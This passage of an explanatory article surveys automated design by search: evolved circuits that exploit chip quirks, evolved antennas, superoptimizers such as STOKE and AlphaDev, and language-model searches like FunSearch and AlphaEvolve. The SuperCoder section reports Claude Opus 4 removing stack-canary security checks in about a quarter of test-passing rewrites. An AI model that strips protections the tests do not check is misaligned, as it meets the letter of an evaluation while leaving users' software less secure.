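As a control, they first designed a simple oscillator by hand, with every block passing its signal to the next, and loaded it into four chips of the same model at room temperature. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. So a circuit without a clock varies from chip to chip even when a person designed it.

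Next they evolved an oscillator, repeating an experiment Thompson published in 1995, before the tone discriminator. A microcontroller counted how many times the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score depended on how close the count came to the target. The best circuit got full marks, but most engineers wouldn't call its output an oscillation. The voltage stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and repeated measurements of its frequency differed from the target by up to 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including the short test and the size of the transistors on modern chips. The evaluator seems a likely cause, since a one-second count doesn't measure how evenly the pulses are spaced, whereas Layzell's formula rewarded steadiness.

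When the evolved circuit was then loaded into three other chips, two produced no output and the third ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. This is far worse than the 6% spread of the hand-made oscillator, so the evolved circuit must have depended on more than the general speed of its chip.

The circuit also depended on temperature. When the researchers heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output fell to 0 volts. The circuit recovered as the chip cooled. After they refrigerated the chip at 7°C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up.

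These tests involved one evolved circuit and a handful of chips, but their results agree with what Thompson saw on different hardware in the 1990s. So do the results of the Bell Labs experiment, whose oscillators were also sensitive to temperature and to the individual chip. The tests did not replicate the tone discriminator. That needs much longer runs, and Whitley and colleagues were still working on it in 2021.

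### Evolving one circuit for many conditions

Thompson had proposed testing each candidate on several chips at once, and he tried it in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998). He listed the conditions that had affected the tone discriminator: temperature, supply voltage, differences in manufacture and packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output, and the circuit's position on the chip. He then used this list to set a target operating envelope.

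He then took the final population of the original experiment and continued the search on five FPGAs kept at the extremes of the operating envelope. A circuit that depended on a peculiarity of one chip would do badly on the others. Some robustness evolved in four of five cases. The result shows that a search can improve robustness when the score depends on it, though testing at the extremes doesn't guarantee that a circuit works everywhere between them.

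In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), Thompson and Layzell repeated the tone task across such an envelope and also offered the circuit an optional 6 MHz clock signal, which the evolved circuit used. When they simulated the design with software that treats every component as a perfect logic gate, the simulation behaved exactly like the real circuit. The original tone discriminator had never worked in simulation. The new circuit apparently needed no hidden physical effect, though it still contained many brief, stray pulses that a human designer would probably have avoided.

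This doesn't show how much of the change came from the wider tests and how much from the clock. The two probably worked together. Stray capacitance varies with the chip and the temperature, whereas an external clock keeps nearly the same time across both, so a search for a design that works on several chips is likely to favor one that uses the clock.

A year earlier, Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) had written in *Explorations in design space* that practically useful but radically unconventional circuits were "in sight". The robust circuit had an unusual layout, but its use of physics was less radical than its predecessor's. Requiring reliability across many chips had removed the most mysterious part of the design.

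### Designs evolved in simulation

If the evaluator is a simulation, candidates can exploit its errors, but not things it leaves out, such as a nearby computer or a defect in the silicon. John Koza, a pioneer of evolving programs and circuits, used SPICE, a standard simulator for analogue electronics. His team evolved many circuits that they couldn't build, because such simulators allow things that real components don't, including extremely high currents. The simulator also held every circuit at 27°C, so the score didn't favour designs that would work at other temperatures.

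Adrian Stoica's group at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory evolved circuits on real transistors. The circuits worked on that hardware but often failed in simulation. The group began testing some candidates of each generation on the hardware and others in software, which favoured designs that worked in both. They also suggested rewarding circuits that behaved *differently* in the two, as a way to look for physical effects that the simulator leaves out.

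Some simulations are accurate enough that designs evolved in them still work when built. The best-known case is the antenna for Space Technology 5 (ST5), a NASA mission of three small satellites. Lohn, Hornby and colleagues evolved antennas in simulation with two different algorithms, then built the best design from each and tested them alongside the contractor's quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four wires wound into a spiral. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both evolved antennas outperformed it. The comparison used manufactured antennas, so the advantage wasn't just an error in the simulator.

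The mission then changed the satellites' orbit, which changed the requirements that the first antenna designs had met. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, a NASA summary, notes that this happened while the antennas were going through flight-qualification tests and that the algorithms needed only minimal changes. The team adjusted the fitness function and evolved new antennas, and the satellites launched on 22 March 2006.

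An evolved antenna is easier to explain than Thompson's chip because its behaviour follows from its shape through well-established equations. Engineers may not be able to give a separate reason for every bend in the wire, but there is no unknown physical effect to look for, as there was in the chip.

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton applied a similar approach to radio-frequency chips in work published in 2024. Simulating how radio waves behave in a complicated metal pattern is slow, so the group trained a neural network to predict the result. A search could then try many patterns and produce a design in minutes. The patterns look almost random, and Sengupta has said people can't really understand them, but the group built and measured working circuits. Using a neural network as the evaluator adds the risk that the search may find patterns for which the prediction is wrong. A full simulation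 can catch many of those errors, and measuring the finished chip also tests the simulation.

In 2025, Mario Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari described gravitational-wave detectors designed by a search program. These instruments use lasers and mirrors, over distances of kilometres, to measure tiny distortions of space. The program optimized arrangements of lasers, mirrors and other optical parts in a simulator. It found many that should outperform the best human design for a next-generation detector, and some could increase the observable volume of space by up to 50 times. The designs exist only in simulation, so nobody has tested them physically.

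The physicists have explained some of these designs and published a collection of 50 so that others could study the rest. One contained an extra three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before reaching the sensor. The ring looked pointless at first, but Adhikari's team eventually connected it with a method for reducing quantum noise that Russian theorists had worked out decades earlier and nobody had tried in an experiment. The team had an advantage over Thompson and Layzell because a researcher can read any quantity in a simulation without disturbing it. Simulated designs can be hard to understand because they are complicated, but every effect in them comes from equations that somebody wrote down.

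### When is it good engineering to rely on such an effect?

Relying on an unplanned effect is a fault if the effect may be missing when people use the design. The radios clearly had this fault, since their output depended on whichever computers happened to be switched on nearby. The circuits that needed an oscilloscope are a less clear case, because once Layzell knew what the oscilloscope was contributing, an engineer could have replaced it with an ordinary resistor and listed that as a part.

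Engineers sometimes tailor a design to an individual chip on purpose. No two manufactured chips are exactly alike, so in demanding applications some miss their specification. Sekanina's *Evolvable Hardware* describes how manufacturers can use an evolutionary algorithm to adjust each chip after it is made, as engineers have done with a filter common in mobile phones. The settings that suit one chip may be useless on another, but they are not meant to be transferred. The adjustment circuitry takes up some space, but the rest of the chip can be smaller and use less power because it no longer has to allow for the worst variations.

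Whitley and colleagues go further and call it wasteful to design around manufacturing imperfections that a circuit could use. They concede that simulation dominates in practice because manufacturers need designs that work on every device. That reason seems decisive for a product that ships in the millions with one configuration. Their argument is stronger where each device gets its own search and test, as the phone filters do.

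Even then, the test covers only the conditions under which it was run. In one simulation reported by Tech Briefs, Stoica evolved an AND gate at 27°C and then raised the temperature to 180°C, where its output deteriorated. He restarted the search at the higher temperature and recovered a close approximation of the gate. According to Sekanina, the same laboratory has recovered the functions of simple circuits on real chips at temperatures from −196°C to 320°C. This could be useful on a spacecraft that nobody can repair, but the spacecraft would have to carry the evaluator and a way to detect that the old design has stopped working.

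## How do superoptimizers find code that programmers would not write?

Superoptimizers find strange code because they try instructions in every order, or at random, regardless of how programmers normally use them. The results can look as odd as an evolved circuit, but they are much easier to explain. Processor manuals document what each instruction does, so a patient reader can trace a short program.

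### Massalin's exhaustive search

Massalin's superoptimizer tried programs from shortest to longest until one behaved like the original. The hard part was comparing programs quickly enough.

Massalin's superoptimizer first compared programs exactly. It worked out a logical formula for each program's output bits in terms of its input bits, and two programs were equivalent if their formulas matched term by term. A single addition could produce about two billion terms. The search tested about 40 programs a second, which limited it to programs of at most three instructions.

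Massalin then switched to running each candidate on a few inputs, chosen so that most wrong programs would fail on the first or second. For signum, which returns a number's sign, the first three inputs were −1000, 0 and 456. These inputs eliminate any program that always returns the same answer and any program that returns its input unchanged. Testing this way raised the speed to 50,000 programs a second, 1,250 times the original rate. But with 100 possible instructions, each instruction added to a program makes the search take 100 times as long, so in the same time the faster test can reach programs only one or two instructions longer.

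The search therefore also had to skip most candidates. If part of a program does the same thing as a shorter sequence, the whole program can't be the shortest one. For example, copying X to Y and then Y back to X is wasteful because the second copy changes nothing. The superoptimizer kept a table of such sequences and rejected any candidate that contained one. Massalin could fill in the table by hand or use the slow exact comparison to find entries.

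With these improvements and a small set of instructions, the superoptimizer could find a 12-instruction program in several hours on a 16 MHz computer. It worked best on code that used only registers, because a pointer can refer to any location in memory and the comparison would have to account for every one. Massalin stopped using the exact comparison and checked the finished programs by reading them, which was practical for programs this short, and reported never finding an incorrect one.

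### The signum program, step by step

Sun's C compiler turned the signum function into nine instructions. Massalin estimated that most assembly programmers would need eight, using comparisons and jumps, and that clever ones could do it in six. The superoptimizer found a version with four instructions and no comparisons or jumps.

The program relies on the carry flag, a bit that the processor sets to 1 when an addition overflows the register or a subtraction borrows. The number x starts in register d0 and the answer ends up in d1, whose initial contents don't matter. Each cell below shows the register the instruction changed, followed by the carry.

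| Instruction | Calculation | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 | x = −2^31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| add d0,d0 | d0 + d0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 1 |
| subx d1,d1 | d1 − d1 − carry | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = −1, carry 1 |
| negx d0 | 0 − d0 − carry | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = −1, carry 1 |
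| addx d1,d1 | d1 + d1 + carry | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 | d1 = −1 |

Doubling x moves its sign bit, which is 1 for negative numbers, into the carry. Subtracting both d1 and the carry from d1 then gives −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise. The third instruction matters only for its effect on the carry, since nothing uses the value it leaves in d0. The last instruction doubles d1 and adds the carry, which gives 0 + 1 for a positive number, 0 + 0 for zero and −2 + 1 for a negative number.

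According to Massalin, the third instruction sets the carry if and only if d0 is nonzero. This is wrong for one input, −2^31, the most negative number that fits in the register. In binary it is a 1 followed by 31 zeros, so doubling it leaves d0 at zero. If Massalin's rule were right, the carry would be 0 and the program would return −2. It actually returns −1, because the second instruction borrows and leaves the carry at 1, so the third computes 0 − 0 − 1 and borrows again.

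The corrected rule is that the carry is 1 after the third instruction whenever x is nonzero. The program also gives the right answer for −2^31, although Massalin tested it only on numbers from −1024 to 1024 and the published explanation did not cover that case.

Massalin also gives a three-instruction version for Intel's 8086 processor. The first instruction copies the sign of x into another register, the second negates x, and the third doubles that other register and adds the carry. This version negates x instead of 2x, so −2^15, the most negative number in its 16-bit registers, is not a special case.

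### Reusable tricks

Massalin thought one of the project's most interesting results was a better understanding of how arithmetic and logical instructions work together. Certain short instruction sequences kept turning up in different programs. For example, the sequence that turns a number's sign into −1 or 0 is the first half of signum and also appears in a program for absolute values.

Another recurring trick is to choose between two numbers without a jump. To find the smaller of X and Y, the program subtracts Y from X, which requires a borrow only if X is smaller. It turns the borrow into a row of all 1s, or all 0s if there was no borrow, and ANDs this with the difference. The result is X − Y if X is smaller and 0 otherwise, so adding Y gives the smaller number.

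One program the superoptimizer found converts numbers to ordinary binary from binary-coded decimal, which stores each decimal digit in its own four bits. In this format, 42 has a 4 in the upper four bits and a 2 in the lower four, which an ordinary binary instruction treats as 16 × 4 + 2 = 66. An upper digit H therefore counts as 16H instead of 10H, making the number too large by 6H. The program isolates the upper digit as 16H, shifts it three places to the right to get 2H, and subtracts that from the original number three times. For 42, this gives 66 − 24 = 42.

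Massalin then had the superoptimizer work on the eight-digit version in three stages. The first six instructions of the resulting program have the same form as the two-digit program, but they convert four pairs of digits at once, each in a different part of the register. The complete program, at 18 instructions, is the longest the superoptimizer ever produced.

Massalin found the superoptimizer most useful for helping assembly programmers improve small sections of code while keeping the overall program maintainable. Using it and another optimizing tool, Massalin wrote the C library's printf function in only 500 bytes. The superoptimizer had little success with division, finding no general method short enough to beat the processor's own divide instruction.

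### How the results entered a compiler

In *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler* (1992), Granlund and Kenner described the GNU Superoptimizer and used it to improve GCC, a widely used free compiler. They wanted to remove conditional jumps, mainly for IBM's RS/6000 processor, because these jumps interrupt the overlapping execution of successive instructions.

A program can often avoid a jump by calculating the result of a comparison as 1 or 0 and using that number in arithmetic. The obvious way to get this number on the RS/6000 took six or seven cycles, and IBM researchers recommended against using it in GCC. Conversations with some of the processor's architects had suggested that many comparisons had no short alternative. The superoptimizer found sequences of at most three instructions for all 16 comparisons.

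A common piece of C code adds 1 to a if b is less than or equal to c. For unsigned numbers, the superoptimizer reduced this to two instructions:

```
subtract b from c        (on this processor, carry = 1 if b ≤ c)
add the carry to a
```

Surprisingly, this takes one fewer instruction than calculating the comparison alone. The RS/6000 had no single instruction for copying the carry into a register, but it could add the carry to a number already in one.

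Granlund and Kenner chose the sequences for GCC by hand. They preferred those that could take constants as operands and needed few spare registers, and they wrote each choice into GCC's description of the processor. GCC could then use these sequences in any program it compiled for the RS/6000, whether or not the programmer knew about them. Like Massalin, they had never found an incorrect sequence, but they advised checking every one because the tests were not exhaustive.

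They also showed that some of Massalin's "shortest" programs were not the shortest. Massalin's program for multiplying by 625 had seven instructions. The same processor has an instruction for calculating memory addresses that can also multiply by 5. Because 625 is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, four of these instructions and two copy instructions are enough, for a total of six. An exhaustive search finds only the shortest program that can be built from the instructions included in the search.

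Changes to the hardware can also make a sequence obsolete. During their work, Granlund and Kenner learned that an upcoming processor in the same family would no longer support three of the RS/6000's unusual instructions in hardware. They ran the search again without those instructions and found that the signed comparisons needed four instructions instead of three.

In a 1993 newsgroup posting, the programmer Dave Gillespie argued that superoptimizers were less useful than they sounded. Their tests could miss boundary cases, so somebody had to read the output carefully, which felt like going back to assembly programming. The GNU Superoptimizer also tried only a few simple constants, such as 1 and −1, so it could not find a trick that depended on the number 17. Gillespie's own application spent most of its time in a 40-instruction loop, which was far too long for an exhaustive search.

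### A database of learned rules

In *Automatic Generation of Peephole Superoptimizers* (2006), Bansal and Aiken removed the need for a person to read each result. Their system collected short instruction sequences from existing programs and searched for faster or smaller replacements for all of them at once. It stored the replacements in a database, which it could apply to a whole program in less than two seconds.

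The system saved time by treating two sequences as the same if they differed only in which registers or constants they used. With further pruning, this reduced the number of three-instruction candidates from 162 billion to about 3 billion. The system ran each candidate on two random machine states and used the results as a "fingerprint" to look up sequences that might be equivalent. It could process about 500,000 candidates a second this way.

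Any match then had to pass 18 tests and an exact equivalence check. Bansal and Aiken found that, contrary to Massalin's experience, some pairs of sequences passed all the tests but failed the exact check. One cause was code that tests whether two calculated values are equal. Random values are almost never equal, so a wrong program that always returns "not equal" can pass the tests. Another was code that writes to two memory addresses, which behaves differently in the rare case where the addresses are the same.

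The optimized code ran between 1.7 and 10 times as fast as GCC's on small, calculation-heavy loops, but only 1–5% faster on full applications. The system had learned about 2,100 rules for speed and 3,000 for size, and a person would probably have written fewer, more general ones. Many of the rules are easy to explain. For example, one takes an instruction that normally sums the differences between two sets of bytes and sets one of them to all zeros, so that the instruction adds up the eight bytes in the other.

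### STOKE's random search

Exhaustive search could not reach the next useful lengths. Schkufza and colleagues wanted to use a large part of the instruction set of 64-bit Intel-compatible processors, which has nearly 400 kinds of instruction. Even without counting the choice of registers, that allows about 10^26 sequences of ten instructions. Their tool, STOKE, gave up on trying them all and took a random walk guided by a cost:

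```
cost = wrong output bits, added up over all the tests
     + penalties for crashes and undefined reads
     + estimated running time

chance of accepting a change
     = min(1, e^(−β × (new cost − old cost)))
```

The constant β controls how readily the search accepts a worse program. If β is 0.1, for example, STOKE accepts about 37% of changes that raise the cost by 10, but less than 1% of those that raise it by 50. Schkufza and colleagues used tests in this formula because the exact equivalence check could handle fewer than 100 programs a second. They saved the exact check for the most promising candidates.

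STOKE's best-known result is a faster version of some code from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The code performs part of a calculation called Montgomery multiplication. It joins two 32-bit numbers into one 64-bit number, multiplies this by another 64-bit number, and adds two more numbers to the 128-bit product. GCC's version does four smaller multiplications and combines their results. STOKE's version has 11 instructions, ran 1.6 times as fast as GCC's, and was slightly faster than the code experts had written by hand.

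STOKE's version shifts one of the 32-bit numbers into the upper half of a register and joins it to the other with an XOR, which works because the two numbers occupy different bits. It then computes the whole 128-bit product with a single instruction. The remaining instructions add the other two numbers, pass on any carry, and move the result to where later code reads it.

Small improvements to GCC's version would not have led to this code, because the two use different methods. A search starting from GCC's version would have to assemble the new method before it could delete the old one, and the program would be slower in the meantime. STOKE therefore starts from random instructions and searches for correct programs without considering speed, then makes those programs faster in a separate phase.

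Schkufza and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, the result was the fastest possible program for this function. The equivalence check established that it was correct, but a random search cannot rule out a faster one.

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* in 2023, treated writing machine code as a game. A neural network added one instruction at a time and learned from a score that rewarded correct output and short or fast code. The researchers applied it to routines that sort three, four or five numbers, which larger sorting programs run very often. Its routine for three numbers used 17 instructions instead of the previous 18, and its routine for five used 42 instead of 46.

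The researchers could explain why the new three-number routine needs one fewer instruction. The older code computes the smallest of the three numbers A, B and C, but an earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so the smaller of A and B is enough. The team translated the new routines into C++, and the LLVM project added them to its standard library. The routines sorted five numbers up to 70% faster, but lists of more than 250,000 numbers only about 1.7% faster.

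The team's exhaustive search found no three-number routine shorter than 17 instructions, but later in 2023 Cassio Neri published a note titled *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*. As with Massalin's multiplication by 625, a minimum holds only for the instructions and conventions that a search allows. Marcel Ullrich and Sebastian Hack later showed that a well-pruned exhaustive search could find small sorting routines much faster than AlphaDev had, without a neural network. The results therefore didn't depend on any special ability of the network, though it found them first.

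### Language models that propose rewrites

In *LPO*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined a language model with an exact equivalence checker, Alive2, to find improvements that LLVM, a compiler used for many programming languages, has missed. The system takes a short sequence from code that LLVM has already optimized and asks the model for a better one. LLVM's optimizer catches syntax errors, a filter discards proposals that don't look useful, and Alive2 tries to prove the rest correct. If Alive2 finds an input on which a proposal is wrong, the model receives that input and gets one more attempt.

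The researchers first tested the system on 25 missed optimizations that people had already reported. It found 22 across all the models they tried, while Souper, a conventional superoptimizer, found 15. With the best model, it found an average of 15.6 per run, but only 10.4 when it did not return errors to the model. This suggests that about a third of the successes depended on a second attempt.

Over eleven months, the system also found 62 new candidates in code from well-known projects. LLVM's developers had fixed 13 of them and confirmed another 28. These rewrites are much less startling than Massalin's. For example, one piece of code replaced any number below 1 with 1, doubled it, and then replaced any result below 16 with 16. The first step is unnecessary because the last one turns any small result into 16 anyway. Experts could easily have written such rules but had not noticed that they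 were missing.

The fixes made little difference to speed. One affected 2,476 files across 68 projects, but none of the fixes that Xu and colleagues timed changed the running time of a standard set of benchmarks by more than 2%, which could have been measurement noise. A year of general LLVM development had no significant effect on the same benchmarks either, so there may be little speed left to gain from small rewrites.

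### Rewriting whole programs

Larger speed-ups came from a system that checked its results only with tests. In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) gave language models small C programs from programming contests, along with the machine-level code that GCC produced at its highest optimization level, and asked for a faster version of that code. The GCC code averaged about 130 lines and often included loops, which STOKE could not handle.

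The researchers tested 23 existing models and trained one of their own. During training, a program received no reward if it failed any test, and a reward equal to its speed-up if it passed them all. The table shows the results for 200 programs held out from training.

| Model | Passed all tests | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0% | 1.02× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.5% | 1.43× |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before training | 61.4% | 1.10× |
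| SuperCoder (the same model after training) | 95.0% | 1.46× |

The averages include every failed or slower program as 1.00×, on the assumption that a user would use GCC's version instead. At least 5% of SuperCoder's outputs and almost half of Claude Opus 4's were wrong. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these failure rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

The true failure rates may be higher, since each program had only about nine tests. Wei and colleagues offer as evidence of the tests' quality that they ran 96.2% of a program's lines on average, but running a line once doesn't show that it works for every value. Massalin's signum program has no jumps, so a single test with x = 5 runs all of it without checking whether it works for −2^31. Wei and colleagues relied on tests because existing equivalence checkers couldn't handle the loops and branches in these programs.

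Some of the changes also removed protections that the tests didn't check for. GCC's code often included a "stack canary", a known value placed in memory that the program checks before a function returns, to detect whether something has overwritten nearby data. Claude Opus 4 removed this check in roughly a quarter of the rewritten programs that passed the tests. These programs still produced the same output for ordinary inputs, so they met the specification that the researchers tested, though they would not meet one that required the protection.

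When an early version of *Improving Assembly Code Performance with Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning* appeared, a comment on the compiler newsgroup where Gillespie had posted in 1993 described its approach as "like asking for trouble". One way to reduce the risk is to use an exact checker during training as well. *LLM-VeriOpt* (2026) did this with a small model by making Alive2's verification result part of the reward.

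### Has anyone studied whether people can read the results?

None of these studies measured how well people could understand the code that language models produced. Wei and colleagues told the models to return only code, without comments, so the output included no explanation of what the models had changed.

The researchers used language models to sort the changes into nine types and checked the results themselves. Claude Opus 4 reorganized loops in 68.2% of the rewritten programs and simplified arithmetic in 45.0%. In one example, it replaced a loop that counts the 1 bits in a number with a single instruction that does the same job. Any programmer who looks up that instruction can understand the change. But most programs contained several changes, and the researchers could not easily tell which ones made a program faster.

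A search usually finds an improvement for particular constants and number sizes. Before compiler developers can use the rewrite, they have to work out the general conditions under which it is valid. Xu and colleagues left this step to LLVM's maintainers but suggested that language models might help with it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (2026) examines this use of language models. With a general rule, a developer knows when the rewrite is safe to use but may still have to work out why.

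## What have searches driven by language models found, and do people understand it?

Mathematicians often have only a way to score answers, unlike compiler researchers, who ask a language model for a faster version of a program they already have. FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve have found high-scoring answers to many mathematical problems. Mathematicians have fully explained some of these answers but still have no explanation for others.

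### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

FunSearch looks for a program that outputs the answer rather than the answer itself. In *Bruhat Intervals That Are Large Hypercubes*, Ellenberg, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026) used it to find pairs of permutations (orderings of a list). In each round, they ran a large collection of Python programs, and a language model then wrote many new ones similar to those whose output scored highest.

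The first program returned the unchanged list twice. The researchers couldn't force the language model to write programs with the right kind of output, but they kept most of the collection usable by giving a low score to programs with the wrong kind. In their prompt, they also asked for short code and small changes, and for no randomness because they might not be able to reproduce a lucky score.

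A call to a language model takes far more computation than a small change to a mathematical object. Georgiev and colleagues argue that searching this way can still be worthwhile because many of the best objects have short descriptions as code. One example is the Hoffman–Singleton graph, a network of 50 points that has as many links as possible without containing a triangle or a loop of four. The mediocre objects on which a direct search gets stuck often have no short description, so a search over programs tends to avoid them.

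AlphaEvolve runs a similar loop on a larger scale.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | one Python function of up to 10–20 lines | a whole file of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Typical number of model outputs | millions | thousands |
| Time to score a program | up to 20 minutes on one processor | hours, on many processors |
| Language model | small, with no benefit from a larger one | larger ones help |
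| Contents of the prompt | earlier programs | earlier programs, background and feedback |

A person can read a whole 20-line function, but few would want to read hundreds of lines that a search has edited thousands of times.

### A rule for every size, or one good object

Mathematicians use these systems in two ways. In the first, which Georgiev and colleagues call "generalizer mode", the program receives a size n and must construct a good object of that size. The evaluator tries many values of n and averages the results. A program that does well on all of them may contain a general rule, which a mathematician can try to prove. This is the harder task, and Ellenberg and colleagues note that a program evolved for one size usually does badly on others.

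In "search mode", each program is a search method rather than a construction, and the evaluator runs it for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best object it can. One call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of objects with little compute. Each new program starts from the best object found so far and has to improve it. The programs that succeed early in a run tend to explore widely, while later ones make small refinements.

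Georgiev and colleagues used search mode when they didn't need to understand the program, and they say the programs it produces are hard to interpret. The final object usually comes from a chain of programs, so someone who reads the last program carefully might learn only how it refined an object that earlier programs had built. People can still study the object itself. The objects that search mode found for one problem related to Kakeya sets led Terence Tao, a co-author of the study, to write a separate paper.

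The best-documented results differ widely in how far people have explained them.

| What the search found | Form of the answer | How far people have explained it |
|---|---|---|
| 512 points in eight dimensions with no three in a line | one object | they can describe it but don't know why it is so large |
| Grids with as many 1s as possible and no forbidden pattern | one object per grid size | some grids have a visible repeating structure |
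| A way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications | one object | they have simplified it |
| Small Nikodym sets | a rule for many sizes | they replaced it with a simpler and better rule |
| Small Kakeya sets | a rule for many sizes | they have proofs and formulas for the size |
| Large hypercubes made of permutations | a rule for many sizes | they have a full proof for every power of two |

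In these six cases, the rules are better explained than the single objects, partly because a rule gives mathematicians something to prove. Another possible reason is that a search finds a general rule only where a fairly simple one exists.

### Objects without a reason

The first result in the table is a cap set. In the card game Set, each of the 81 cards has four features with three possible values, and players look for three cards that are all the same or all different on every feature. A cap set in four dimensions is a collection of cards that contains no such triple. In eight dimensions, each card would have eight features and there would be 6,561 cards. The largest known cap set had 496 of them until FunSearch found one with 512.

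A computer can easily check the result. Any two cards determine the third card that would complete a triple, so the computer only has to go through the 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third card is never in the collection. The result is harder to explain. In the 2023 *Nature* paper that introduced FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues simplified the evolved function by hand and noticed similarities to the best cap set in six dimensions. Ellenberg, who worked on both papers, wrote with his colleagues in 2026 that they still had no satisfying explanation of why the set is so large, and that there may not be one.

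Reading the code was more useful in a related problem from the same *Nature* paper. The researchers noticed that one evolved program treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three. They then searched only for objects with this kind of symmetry, which let them reach larger cases and improve a bound on how fast cap sets can grow.

In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) looked for the grids in the second row of the table. The task is to fill a grid with as many 1s as possible so that no three rows and three columns cross only at 1s. For 11 rows and 21 columns, they found a grid with 116. Other mathematicians had already proved that no such grid of that size could hold more, so 116 is the maximum. The search settled two other sizes in the same way, for $15 to $30 each.

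The team published the programs behind these three grids and four others that matched known values. Three of the seven start from a stored grid, remove some 1s at random and add others back. Two build the grid from rows that repeat the same pattern with a shift, which is at least the start of an explanation. The last two do little more than print a grid written out in the code. They are easy to follow, but they don't show how to find the grid or fill a larger one.

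Some objects may have no individual explanation because each is only one of a vast number of solutions. Dorward (2026), in *On the Number of Symmetric Chain Decompositions of the Minuscule Lattices*, used AlphaEvolve on a problem that Richard Stanley posed in 1980. It concerns collections of different whole numbers from 1 to n, where one step up means raising a number by 1 or adding a new 1. Stanley asked whether all the collections can always be divided into chains of single steps, each starting as far above the bottom as it ends below the top.

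Nobody has proved that such a division always exists, but Dorward conjectures that the number of divisions grows faster than exponentially with n. He also examined the methods in AlphaEvolve's programs, which relied on approximate versions of operations that act on the whole structure, and concluded that a division comes from complicated global constraints instead of simple local rules. He suggests viewing each division as an arbitrary choice of route. If he is right, explaining why there are so many divisions matters much more than explaining the details of any particular one.

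### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

The standard way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and using his method twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for 4 × 4 matrices. AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system, reduced this to 47 in 2022, but only in a special arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve's method from 2025 needs 48 and works for ordinary and complex numbers.

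AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical optimization program and evolved a better one, which then found the matrix multiplication method. The method is a list of 48 products and instructions for adding them up. A computer checks it by expanding all the formulas and comparing them with the definition of matrix multiplication, which requires checking 4,096 small equations.

AlphaEvolve's formulas use complex numbers even if the matrices contain only ordinary ones. Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) removed this complication in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*. They used the fact that a change of coordinates turns one multiplication method into another with the same number of products:

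```
(U A V⁻¹) × (V B W⁻¹) = U (A × B) W⁻¹
```

Here A and B are the matrices to multiply, and U, V and W are any fixed matrices that have inverses. The three researchers found a choice of coordinates that left only fractions in the formulas. Their version works in any number system that allows division by 2, and they found a way to do it with fewer additions. These changes made the method simpler and more useful, but they didn't explain why 48 products should be enough.

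### Rules that mathematicians could prove

AlphaEvolve's Kakeya sets in three dimensions went through a complete sequence of checks. The space has p³ points, where p is a prime number, and the set must contain a line in every direction. For every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve's rule gives a set of this size:

```
(1/4)p³ + (7/8)p² − 1/8
```

For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. Deep Think derived the formula from AlphaEvolve's program, and the mathematicians compared the formula with the sizes they had recorded for several primes. AlphaProof, a third Google system, then turned Deep Think's argument into a machine-checked proof, which was possible because the argument, though long, was fairly elementary. The four-dimensional case, with its link to elliptic curves, was too difficult for AlphaProof and had no exact formula to compare with the recorded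 sizes, so people had to check its proof by hand.

The four-dimensional construction was more familiar than it first looked. After trivial changes of variable, it matched a published construction everywhere except on one three-dimensional slice of the space, where the two were still fairly similar. Nobody had explicitly given AlphaEvolve that publication. Georgiev and colleagues think mathematicians could have found the construction by trial and error, though it would have taken a long time.

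AlphaEvolve's construction of a Nikodym set inspired mathematicians to find a better one, which they understand well, but they never needed a full account of the original. In a Nikodym set, every point of the space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated curved surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing. The mathematicians switched to simpler surfaces and added a probabilistic argument. Their construction was better than both AlphaEvolve's and the best one previously published, and Tao wrote it up separately.

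### The Bruhat hypercube

Ellenberg and colleagues give the fullest account of how people came to understand an AlphaEvolve program. Their problem concerns permutations of the numbers from 0 to n − 1. Swapping two numbers that are in increasing order moves a permutation up in the Bruhat order. The interval between two permutations contains every permutation on an upward path from one to the other. Some intervals are hypercubes of dimension d, meaning they have the same structure as the strings of d bits, where a step up changes a 0 to a 1.

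A small case shows how this can happen. The interval from 0213 to 3120 contains the 16 permutations whose first two numbers include one from {0, 1} and one from {2, 3}. Four independent choices determine such a permutation:

- whether the smaller number comes first in the first pair;
- whether the smaller number comes first in the second pair;
- whether 0 or 1 is in the first pair;
- whether 2 or 3 is in the first pair.

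The interval is therefore a hypercube of dimension 4, and its two ends differ in all four choices.

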